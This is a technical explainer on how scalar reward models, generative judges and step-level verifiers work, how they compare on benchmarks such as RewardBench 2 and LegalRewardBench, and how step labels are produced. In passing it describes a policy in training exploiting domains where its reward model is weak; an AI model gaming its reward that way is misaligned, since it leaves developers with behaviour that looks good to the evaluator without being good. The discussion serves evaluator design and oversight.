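# Scalar reward models, generative judges and step-level verifiers: how each fails and which to trust for which task

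## What the three kinds of evaluator compute

An evaluator is a trained model that grades another model's output. Developers use evaluators to pick the best of several answers, throw out bad training data, check the work of AI agents and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The model being graded is called the policy.

A scalar reward model returns one number for a whole response. A generative judge writes its verdict as text, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. A step-level verifier, also called a process reward model (PRM), scores each step of a solution. Developers usually build all three from language models, often of the same kind as the policy. The three differ in their output layers and training labels.

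A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, which summarises the text up to that point. An output layer turns the hidden state into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these logits to probabilities. To write text, the model draws the next token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. An evaluator's verdict comes either from a hidden state or from the token probabilities.

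### One number from a head

To make a scalar reward model, developers remove the output layer and attach a much smaller one, a head. The appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes this swap for models of the GPT-3 design. In the standard version, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out with code, the head takes the hidden state h at the last token of the response and returns a weighted sum of its entries plus a constant:

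r = w · h + b

The numbers acquire a meaning only through training. The usual data are preference pairs: a prompt, two responses to it, and a mark for the one that an annotator preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, turns two scores into the probability of a preference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is 0.5. Suppose a policy writes two solutions, A and B, to a maths problem. If the reward model scores A at 2.1 and B at 0.9, the difference is 1.2, and the probability that an annotator prefers A is σ(1.2), or about 0.77.

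Training looks for weights that make the annotators' actual choices probable. For each pair it minimises the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the scores above, the loss is 0.26 if the annotator chose A and 1.46 if the annotator chose B. Each update raises the chosen response's score relative to the other, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice (0.23 if the annotator chose A, 0.77 if B). Pairs therefore change the model little when it already confidently favors the annotator's choice.

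Developers have varied this recipe without settling on a better one. The InstructGPT team had annotators rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. They kept all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch because spreading them across batches made the reward model overfit. Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin inside the σ and made it larger when annotators had a stronger preference. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains.

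Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Add a constant c to both and it cancels:

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

Adding 5 to scores of 2.1 and 0.9 gives 7.1 and 5.9, which produce the same 0.77 and the same loss. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because the two responses in a training pair always answer the same prompt. The b in the head is one such constant, so this loss never changes it. A score of 2.1 therefore need not mean the same quality on one prompt as on another. Scores are probably somewhat comparable across prompts because one network produces them all, but the training objective does not ensure this.

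A developer who has outcome labels, which mark whether the final answer is right, can train the same head differently. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p = σ(r). The loss is then binary cross-entropy:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Adding a constant to the score now changes the loss. Raising r from 2.1 to 7.1, for example, moves p from 0.89 to above 0.99. The score is now meaningful on its own, because it gives the model's estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Such an evaluator is called an outcome reward model (ORM). Some ORMs make this prediction at every token of the solution, always with the final outcome as the target, and then average the predictions or take the lowest.

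The name "outcome reward model" does not tell a user which loss the developer chose, because some papers use it for a model trained on pairs of one right and one wrong solution. Lambert points out that this is still a Bradley–Terry model. Its scores are therefore defined only up to an additive constant, even though its labels came from checking answers.

### A verdict in words

A generative judge is a language model that keeps its output layer. The developer puts the question, the response and an instruction into the prompt, and the model writes a verdict. In the pointwise format, the prompt holds a single response. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) ends the prompt with "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. It trains the model with the usual language-model loss, −log of the probability of the next token, with "Yes" as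 the target after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones.

The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" rarely add up to one, since every other token in the vocabulary has a share too. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, therefore normalise:

score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

Suppose a judge assigns solution A a probability of 0.60 for "Yes" and 0.15 for "No". The normalised score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. If solution B gets 0.70 for "Yes" and 0.30 for "No", its normalised score is 0.70. B ranks above A on the raw probability of "Yes" but below A after normalisation, so the choice of scoring rule can change a ranking.

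An answer-only judge gives the verdict at once. A reasoning judge writes out a check of the solution first, and the probability of "Yes" then depends on what it happened to write. Sampling the check several times and averaging reduces that dependence:

score = (1/K) × [P("Yes" | check 1) + … + P("Yes" | check K)]

If a generative judge checks one solution three times and gives "Yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, the score is their average, 0.65. Zhang and colleagues averaged over 32 checks, and Lee and colleagues over 10 or 16. Averaging repeated checks doesn't help with a scalar reward model, because it returns the same number every time for the same text.

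An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how the extra text can help a judge catch an error. In the problem, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for the bundle. A solution priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16. A model with a scoring head gave this solution 0.999. The reasoning judge recomputed the bundle price, marked the step as wrong and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015 across its checks. This is a hand-picked example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

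Reasoning judges are trained on written checks, but few datasets contain any. Researchers usually have a language model write the checks and keep only those whose verdict matches the known label. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a worthless check passes this filter half the time by luck. To address this, Zhang and colleagues also showed the writing model a correct reference solution, which they left out when training the judge.

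In the pairwise format, the prompt holds two responses, and the verdict is "A" or "B". In the best-known pairwise prompt, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the judge is told to write a short explanation and then one of three marks, for A, for B or for a tie. As with "Yes" and "No", a user can compare the probabilities of the two verdict tokens instead of just reading the winner. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between them, |log P(A) − log P(B)|, to determine whether the judge should think further. By default, the judge stops after one token only if the gap is at least 5, which means odds of roughly 150 to 1.

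Developers often train pairwise judges by reinforcement learning on preference data. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, and the reward depends on whether the verdict matches the annotator's. *CAMEL* gives +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, while other systems give 1 or 0. A correct verdict therefore earns the same reward whether the judge reasoned soundly or guessed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20–30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, even in state-of-the-art judges. They added a bonus to the reward when the verdict was correct and the judge's main points also matched those of a human critic.

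Pairwise verdicts can't always be reduced to differences between scores, because scores put candidates in a single order, whereas a pairwise judge can place A above B, B above C and C above A. Pairwise judging also takes more evaluations when there are many candidates. Sixteen responses need 16 pointwise scorings, but 120 comparisons if every pair meets once. Some formats fall between the two, such as picking the best of four responses. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) asked generative judges either to do this or to rate each response alone, and reported results from whichever format suited the model better.

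### A score for every step

A step-level verifier needs a solution that someone has cut into steps, often simply at blank lines. Its training data carry process labels, one mark per step for whether that step is right. Annotators, sampled continuations or a stronger model supply these marks, and all three make mistakes. The most common design again uses a head, which this time returns a score at the end of every step:

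s(t) = estimated probability that step t is right, given the problem and steps 1 to t

The loss is the same binary cross-entropy as for outcome labels, summed or averaged over the steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also lists squared error, (s − y)², which suits fractional labels, and a pairwise Bradley–Terry loss for comparing two partial solutions. Some verifiers use three classes (correct, neutral, incorrect) instead of two.

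Many uses require one score per solution, so the user must combine the step scores. Suppose the verifier scores the four steps of solution A at 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97.

| Rule | Score for A | What drives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | The most doubtful step alone |
| Product | 0.36 | Every step, with a penalty for length |
| Mean | 0.83 | The general level, so one bad step can vanish |
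| Last step | 0.97 | The final step alone |

With the same verifier and a pass mark of 0.5, A fails if its overall score is the minimum or the product of its step scores, and passes if it is the mean or the last step's score.

The product has the clearest interpretation. If each score were the true probability that a step is right given that all earlier ones are, the product would be the probability that the whole chain is right. But multiplying the scores also compounds their small errors, so twenty steps at 0.95 each give 0.36 even though no step looks suspicious. The mean can stay too high despite a weak step. For a twenty-step solution with nineteen steps at 0.97 and one at 0.40, it is 0.94.

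The last-step rule depends on how steps are labeled. Under a common convention, every step after a wrong one is also labeled wrong, so the last step's label covers the whole chain and equals the outcome label. A verifier that had fully learned this convention would not score a step 0.97 right after scoring one 0.40. But developers who follow the convention usually cut off each training solution at its first wrong step, as Lee and colleagues do. A verifier trained this way has seen no steps that follow an error, so its scores for them are unreliable.

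The choice of rule seems to matter less on real solutions than the example suggests. Lee and colleagues tried all four rules and found only marginal differences, with the minimum slightly ahead overall. But benchmark averages can hide individual cases like A, and a user has to set any pass mark for one particular rule.

### Two choices, four designs

Evaluators differ in whether the verdict comes from a head or from text, and in whether it covers the whole answer or each step. "Scalar" and "generative" refer to the first difference, and "step-level" refers to the second. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats the two as separate dimensions, and Lee and colleagues built and compared all four combinations.

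| | Whole answer | Each step |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Scalar reward model. Trains on preference pairs (Bradley–Terry loss) or outcome labels (cross-entropy). | Step-level verifier with a head. Trains on process labels (cross-entropy at each step). |
| Text | Generative judge. Trains on verdicts and written checks (next-token loss) or on a reward for the right verdict. | Step-level verifier that writes. Trains on written checks with a verdict per step (next-token loss). |

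The bottom-right design is the least familiar. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the model labels each step "correct" or "incorrect" in turn and stops at the first incorrect one. It then answers whether the whole solution is correct, and the score is the normalised probability of "Yes", averaged over several samples. This version needs no separate rule for combining step scores, because the answer in the training texts is "Yes" only where every step passed, which in effect builds in the minimum rule. Other versions write a critique of each step and use the probability of "yes" after it as that step's score, so the user must again choose how to combine the scores.

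The line between head and text is thinner than the table makes it look. For an answer-only judge, the normalised score can also take the form

P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No")) = σ(logit of "Yes" − logit of "No")

Each logit is a weighted sum of the entries in the same hidden state, so the difference between the two logits is too. For solution A the difference is 1.39, which gives a score of σ(1.39) = 0.80. An answer-only judge is therefore a scalar model whose head comes from its training as a text generator. Written reasoning changes the computation more than the different head does, because it puts new text between the response and the verdict.

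### Where decision models fit

Decision models sit on this border. They are language models with a head that returns a probability for each allowed answer to a question, without writing any text. TypeSafe launched the first model described this way, Jev, on September 15, 2026, and has not published its architecture. Many open models followed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) gives the example of Perplexity Decider, the language model Qwen3.8-27B with a decision head in place of its text output.

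A request to a decision model contains a text and one or more questions, each with its own list of options. Questions can ask for a yes or no, for a choice from a list, or for a level on a scale. The model computes a logit z for every option and applies softmax to those logits alone:

p(option k) = e^(z(k)/T) / [e^(z(1)/T) + … + e^(z(n)/T)]

T is the temperature, a single number that developers often fit after training. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. With two options whose logits differ by 1.39, the leading option gets 0.80 at T = 1 and 0.67 at T = 2. For a question answered on a scale, *Zuse* (2026), a decision model for European languages, reports the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities.

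In the table of four designs, decision models belong in the row for heads, and their column depends on whether the user asks about a whole answer or one step. They differ from scalar reward models in two ways. The user supplies the options with each request, so one model can grade correctness, tone and safety without retraining. The user can also include two responses in one prompt, whereas a scalar reward model typically scores each response separately. Unlike reasoning judges, decision models don't generate any text.

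*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed the first 28 papers on these models and found that the open versions use several training objectives. Two models combine cross-entropy with a Brier term, the squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome. A third uses ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers, and a fourth uses reinforcement learning that aims for calibrated probabilities.

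The head itself appears to have little effect on these models' accuracy. Rastogi (2026), in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, trained five kinds of readout on the same small language model with the same data. One had 27 million new parameters and another half a million, yet all five scored between 81.3% and 82.0% on the types of data they had trained on. Replacing the underlying 0.6-billion-parameter language model with a 4-billion-parameter one added 4 points on those types of data and 11 points on unfamiliar sources. Tang and Zheng similarly concluded from the early papers that, at equal training, a dedicated head had shown no accuracy advantage over reading the probabilities of ordinary answer tokens. For someone choosing an evaluator, the size of the underlying model and the training labels deserve more attention than the shape of the head.

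### The four jobs

An evaluator can have four jobs in an oversight pipeline, a system in which models check the work of other models. Each job has different requirements for the score.

Ranking candidates is the least demanding use of an evaluator. In best-of-N, the policy generates N responses to one prompt and the system keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. Only the order within a prompt matters, so the free constant in a Bradley–Terry score doesn't affect which response is kept. Any of the four designs can rank, though the step-level ones may first need a rule for combining step scores.

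Accepting or rejecting single responses at a fixed threshold, for example to filter training data or decide which answers go to a human, requires a score that means the same thing on every prompt. A Bradley–Terry loss does not ensure this. Cross-entropy on outcome labels at least trains the score to be a probability, as does training a judge's "Yes" score on right and wrong answers. Users still have to measure whether answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

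Step scores can show where an error occurs, as they do for step 3 of solution A. A judge's written critique can also do this if the critique is sound, but a single score for the whole response cannot. A search system can use step scores while the policy is still generating a solution, and abandon a partial solution as soon as a step gets a low score.

The fourth job is supplying a training reward. The policy produces responses, the evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A whole-answer evaluator gives one reward at the end of a response, while a step-level verifier can give one after each step. Some algorithms, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtract the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, which again removes the free constant. The evaluator's mistakes remain, and in this job the policy learns from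 them. Pan and colleagues also note that as the policy's responses drift during training, the evaluator has to score text increasingly unlike its own training data.

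## Comparing evaluators on published benchmarks

Most people choosing an evaluator start with a benchmark table. These benchmarks consist of prompts, each with two or more responses and a label for the best one. An evaluator's accuracy is the share of prompts on which it prefers the response labeled best. RewardBench 2 is a good first example because it scores scalar reward models and generative judges on the same items. Malik and colleagues released it in June 2025 and published an updated version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

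Step-level verifiers have their own benchmarks, such as ProcessBench and Hard2Verify. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that telling right answers from wrong ones and finding wrong steps are different abilities. A high score for one therefore does not imply a high score for the other.

### What RewardBench 2 measures

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that real users put to chatbots.

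| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors, even subtle ones | Two language models that had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" | Code that checks the constraint |
| Maths | 183 | Correct answer | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check of every item |
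| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as a rubric requires | GPT-4o with the rubric, then a manual check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | The construction: a model altered the prompt to produce off-topic responses |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | Manual check |

In the first five domains of RewardBench 2, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, and the evaluator has to rank the right one first. Random guessing would score 25%, compared with 50% on the many benchmarks that use pairs, so a score of 37% on RewardBench 2 is poor but better than chance. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs and easier material, so scores on the two are not comparable.

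The Ties score combines two tests. Suppose the prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, and a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0. The model passes the first test because both right answers outscore the wrong one. It passes the second because the lower-scoring right answer leads the wrong one by 1.6, more than the 0.4 gap between the two right answers. If "red" scored 5.0, the model would fail the second test, because the gap between "red" and "green" (2.4) would exceed the gap between "green" and "brown" (1.6). A policy trained on such scores would gain more from always saying "red" than from avoiding wrong answers.

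The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, weighted equally. Since Ties has 102 prompts and Focus has 495, one Ties prompt affects the average almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. Few users have a workload split evenly across the six domains.

### Similar averages, opposite strengths

In the June 2025 version, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model acting as a judge, averaged 77.2, and the scalar reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B averaged 76.7. The judge led by 55.3 to 37.2 on precise instructions, however, and the scalar model led by 95.8 to 90.9 on safety. The judge is therefore the better choice for filtering answers by format, and the scalar model for filtering them by safety, even though their averages are nearly equal.

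The ICLR version gives Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly higher scores and adds stronger competitors. These are six of its 21 leading entries:

| Evaluator | Kind | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Trained judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
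| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General-purpose judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General-purpose judge | 77.7 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 84.1 | 80.9 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 76.7 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | General-purpose judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

The pattern in the first pair is not peculiar to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 21 entries include four general-purpose judges (two Gemini and two Claude models) and 15 models that Malik and colleagues do not mark as judges. Matching each of the four with each of the 15 gives 60 pairs. The judge scores higher on maths in 56 of them, while the other model scores higher on safety in 55 and on focus in 55. Precise instructions are less clear-cut, with the judge scoring higher in 46 pairs and tying in two. The pairs overlap heavily, since they involve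 only four judges from two companies.

This pattern has exceptions. Claude Opus 4 is as weak on precise instructions as many scalar models, and the Skywork model beats every judge in that domain. Skywork's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro there amounts to only seven of 160 prompts, however, and could easily be luck. Gemini's 12-point lead in maths is too large to be luck. Malik and colleagues note that the safety filters of commercial models may have blocked some of the requests, so some of the safety gap may have nothing to do with judgment.

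LMUnit counts as a judge, but its scores on maths, safety and focus look more like a scalar model's than like Gemini's. Contextual AI trained it specifically to evaluate. The split in this table may therefore be mostly between general-purpose models and models trained to evaluate, and only partly between models that generate text and models with a scalar head.

### The newer comparisons

A scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters leads the ICLR table, ahead of every judge. But all four general-purpose judges date from 2025 and their successors are much stronger, so its lead over judges may not have lasted.

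Two papers from November 2026 compare general-purpose judges, trained judges and scalar models on the original RewardBench and on RM-Bench. RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the length and style of the responses. *FastGuide* (2026) summarizes its wrong responses as containing a small but decisive error, unsafe guidance or an unnecessary refusal, so an evaluator that judges responses by their polish scores poorly.

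Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge called STEP-GRM. It writes a list of criteria, compares the two responses on each and then gives a verdict, and its training rewards the separate comparisons as well as the verdict. Here is the 8-billion-parameter version next to the scalar model with the best average in the same comparison:

| Evaluator | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench maths | RM-Bench code | Average of the two benchmarks |
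|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 93.8 | 67.3 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 80.6 |
| STEP-GRM-Qwen3-8B (trained judge) | 87.2 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 64.2 | 81.5 |

In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for a judge that lists the differences between two responses before it writes criteria. The judge's average score is again less than a point from that of ArmoRM, the best scalar model in the comparison, but each leads clearly on one of the benchmarks. The judge scores 86.1 on RewardBench to ArmoRM's 90.4, and 76.1 on RM-Bench to ArmoRM's 67.7. The two papers share a first author, training data and most of their baselines, so they are not two independent confirmations.

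Their scalar baselines are also old. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM came out in 2024, as did the Claude and GPT models used as general-purpose judges. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a newer scalar model, the Skywork V2 model that leads RewardBench 2, and lists it at 92.8 on RM-Bench, 17 points above STEP-GRM. The November results show that better training improves judges, but they are not evidence that judges now beat scalar models on RM-Bench. *RIGHTDIFF* says its judge surpasses all open-source reward models, but this is true only of the models in its table.

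The same Skywork V2 model scores 80.0 on JudgeBench, which pairs correct responses with subtly wrong ones in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The labels are based on checkable answers and both responses in a pair come from one model, so style does little to help an evaluator identify the correct response.

LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in 2024. PPE contains 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 sampled responses. Its models are now old, but their results offer another test of the RewardBench 2 pattern. On maths, the best judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) reached 86% and the best scalar model 79%, but on checkable instructions the best scalar model led the best judge, 64% to 58%.

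PPE also shows that a high RewardBench score doesn't guarantee agreement with human preferences. On Arena's hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scored 93.8 on RewardBench, agreed with only 56.6% of the human votes, compared with 59.8% for a baseline based on response length. Malik and colleagues suspect that developers had come to optimize for the original RewardBench, because scores on it tracked RewardBench 2 scores less closely for outside models than for reward models Malik's team had trained.

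Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test of all three groups with current judges. Their benchmark, *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, has 1,331 pairs of responses to legal tasks in Chinese, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. They showed each pair to the generative models in both orders and averaged the results.

| Evaluator | Kind | All pairs | Knowledge | Decisions | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
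| Claude Opus 4.7 | General-purpose judge | 86.9 | 91.8 | 87.5 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | General-purpose judge | 83.7 | 93.0 | 73.0 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | Trained judge | 78.3 | 78.4 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 72.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 70.9 | 68.3 | 75.0 | 63.7 |

The strongest general-purpose judges lead by a wide margin, while the best trained judge and the best scalar model are one or two pairs apart. The last two rows matter most to someone working from a general leaderboard, because their order reverses in law. The Llama-based Skywork model beat the Qwen-based one by almost six points on RewardBench 2 but trails it by seven in law. The language of the prompts may explain part of this, since Qwen comes from a Chinese company, but a buyer with Chinese legal work who trusted the general ranking would have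 picked the weaker of the two. Even the strong judges are uneven, and GPT-5.5 falls behind both of these small scalar models on decision tasks, such as predicting a court's sentence.

The finding from the 2025 table that holds up best is that evaluators with nearly equal averages repeatedly have large, opposite leads in individual categories. General-purpose judges' advantage in maths also recurs in PPE, but their advantage on precise instructions does not. Scalar models' advantage on safety appears on both versions of RewardBench but disappears on RM-Bench, where STEP-GRM scores 93.9 and the best scalar model in its table scores 92.4. Neither judges nor scalar models lead consistently when both have been trained for evaluation.

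### What the scores leave out

Benchmark accuracy measures agreement with labels, and language models produced some of those labels. For RewardBench 2's factuality domain, GPT-4o marked responses as accurate or inaccurate, and Malik and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed. People only did spot checks. The labels can therefore still contain mistakes that both models make, and the dropped items probably include many of the hardest. Over half of the items also use wrong responses written by models told to insert errors. Evaluators catch these errors more easily than natural ones, so the factuality score probably overstates their ability.

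Human checks don't remove the problem when people disagree. In LegalRewardBench, a proprietary model scored the open-ended responses against rubrics written by legal annotators, and a pair stayed in only if an annotator agreed with the resulting preference. In a further blind check of 5% of the pairs, two people agreed on about 79%, or 84% excluding ties. Claude Opus 4.7 already agrees with the labels more often than that, so it is hard to say what a judge that scored 90% would be better at.

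A generative judge's score also depends as much on the prompt as on the model, so a published score is a fair forecast only for someone who uses the same setup. On PPE's maths questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 86% with one standard judging prompt and 63% with another. Extra information can matter even more than the choice of model. When Huang and colleagues added a reference answer to the legal prompts, the open model Qwen3-14B rose from 77.8 to 86.1, almost level with Claude Opus 4.7 without a reference answer.

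Whether benchmark accuracy predicts useful results depends on what the evaluator is used for. To test best-of-N, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on seven tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions. The average quality of their picks correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. This is a strong correlation, but the models ranged from very bad to good, and a wide range raises a correlation. The benchmark is less dependable for ranking models with similar scores. For example, a model that scored 60.0 picked better responses than one that scored 68.7. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger ones gave so many correct responses that the choice of reward model made less difference.

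Benchmark scores track results less closely when the reward model is used for training. Malik and colleagues trained one policy with 17 different reward models. Nine of these had benchmark scores ranging from about 50 to 69, yet they produced policies within 1.2 points of each other. The three with the highest benchmark scores produced clearly worse policies, apparently because they descended from a different model than the policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, also found that more accurate judges often produced worse policies.

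LMArena trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of nine reward models and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting policies. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. LMArena's explanation is that a policy in training can exploit any domain where its reward model is weak. Nine models is a small sample, but looking at the lowest relevant score before the average is still sensible because it takes no extra work.

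### From the table to one's own task

The first step is to find the benchmark domain nearest to the task and ignore the overall average. For checking format rules, that might be the precise instructions domain in RewardBench 2. For Chinese legal drafting, it might be the writing level of LegalRewardBench. The next step is to compare evaluators within that domain, treating small gaps as ties. If two or three candidates remain, it's worth keeping at least one of each kind, since the published tables give no reliable reason to exclude either kind. It also helps to check the release dates of the models that a new evaluator is reported to beat.

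The table is only enough to shortlist evaluators. The final choice should rest on a small labeled sample from the actual workload. The sample should contain 200 different prompts, each with two of the policy's responses. Someone who knows the task should mark the better response in each pair without seeing any evaluator's verdict. Where code can check the answers, it should provide the labels instead. Multiple pairs from the same prompt would add less information than pairs from different prompts, because an evaluator tends to get them all right or all wrong.

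Suppose an evaluator agrees with 160 of the 200 labels. Its measured accuracy p is 0.80, and the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) ≈ 0.028

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or about 5.5 points, so the accuracy on the whole workload plausibly lies between 74.5% and 85.5%. The Wilson interval, a slightly more careful formula that also works near 0% and 100%, gives 73.9% to 85.0%. This evaluator passes if the task needs at least 70% accuracy, but we can't tell from this sample whether it reaches 80%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many labels, about 800.

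Two evaluators should judge the same items, because then only the items that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference between their scores. If evaluator A is right on 164 of 200 items and B on 156, there might be 24 items that only A gets right and 16 that only B does. A leads by 4 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +10, so B could still be better. With 40 items that only one evaluator gets right, the split would have to be about 27 to 13 before luck became an unlikely explanation. When the split is closer than that, cost and speed are reasonable grounds for choosing.

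A second person should label perhaps 50 of the items independently. If the two people agree on only 80% of them, as in the legal benchmark, the labeling instructions probably need revising before any evaluator's score means much.

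## Choosing between scoring the whole answer and scoring each step

A labeled sample can show which of two evaluators does better on a task, but someone still has to choose which kinds to train or try. For tasks with worked solutions, such as maths problems, legal questions or diagnoses, a large part of that choice is whether to score the whole answer or each step.

The argument for scoring each step is that it shows where a solution went wrong. Suppose a thirty-step solution ends in a wrong answer because of a slip in step 12. An outcome label marks the whole solution as a failure, so an evaluator needs many such examples to learn which kinds of step are to blame. A process label marks step 12 as the error. Process labels also identify flawed steps when two mistakes cancel out and the final answer is correct, whereas an outcome label would mark that solution as right.

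Early evidence favored scoring each step. *StepWiser* (2025), a paper on judges that grade steps, credits Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI with first showing, in 2023, that a verifier trained on step labels could clearly beat one trained on final-answer labels at best-of-N, which means picking the best of N sampled answers. Selecting answers with their step-level verifier solved 78% of a representative subset of MATH, a set of competition problems. They also released PRM800K, the 800,000 human step labels used to train the verifier. Results for training policies were less one-sided. Lee and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which outcome feedback produced policies with about the same final-answer accuracy as step feedback.

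### Where step labels come from

Having people mark each step is the most trusted method and the most expensive. PRM800K contains only maths problems, and Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScalePRM* that it covers only about 12,000 of them. Annotators can miss subtle mistakes, but the bigger problem is that few developers can pay lawyers or doctors to mark hundreds of thousands of steps. Zheng and colleagues describe a compromise in which people label only the steps where automated signals are uncertain.

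Monte Carlo estimation replaces the annotator with repeated sampling. A language model starts from the end of step t and finishes the solution several times, often eight. The soft label for step t is the share of these continuations that reach the known correct answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. If three of eight succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

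Step labels estimated from continuations measure the chance of success from step t onward, not whether step t is right. A wrong step may pass because a strong model repairs it later, and a sound step may fail because a weak model goes wrong afterwards. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels from seven continuation models with human labels from PRM800K and found that they matched on only 61% to 67% of steps. Size alone doesn't fix the problem, since labels from a 32-billion-parameter general model matched the human labels less often than those from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for maths. When a second model removed continuations that explicitly corrected step t, agreement rose to between 67% and 71%.

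The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two models label the same 1,000 solutions. The models agreed on 79% of steps, and agreed less on longer solutions. The method also takes a lot of compute. Labeling nearly a million steps took them about 23,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 83 seconds of GPU time per step.

The third method is to have a language model read the solution and mark each step. This works in any subject, but a verifier trained on those marks misses the same kinds of errors as the model that made them. *SCAN* (2025) describes the method as distilling a large model's ability to detect errors into a smaller one.

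*VersaPRM* (2025) used this method to label solutions in 14 subjects. It gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the question, the right answer and a solution, and prompted it to find the first bad step. The prompt counted a step as bad if it was wrong, was off-topic, led to a dead end or took too much effort to verify, so some steps labeled "wrong" may only be unclear. The researchers checked 30 questions by hand and agreed with 83% of the passes the model gave.

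Showing the marking model the right answer may cause errors. Rahman and colleagues found that the model then focused on the outcome, passing flawed steps when the final answer was right and failing sound steps when it was wrong. They got better labels by withholding the answer, having a model check each solution 16 times, and taking a majority vote on each step. On 788 steps they marked themselves, the voted labels matched theirs 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

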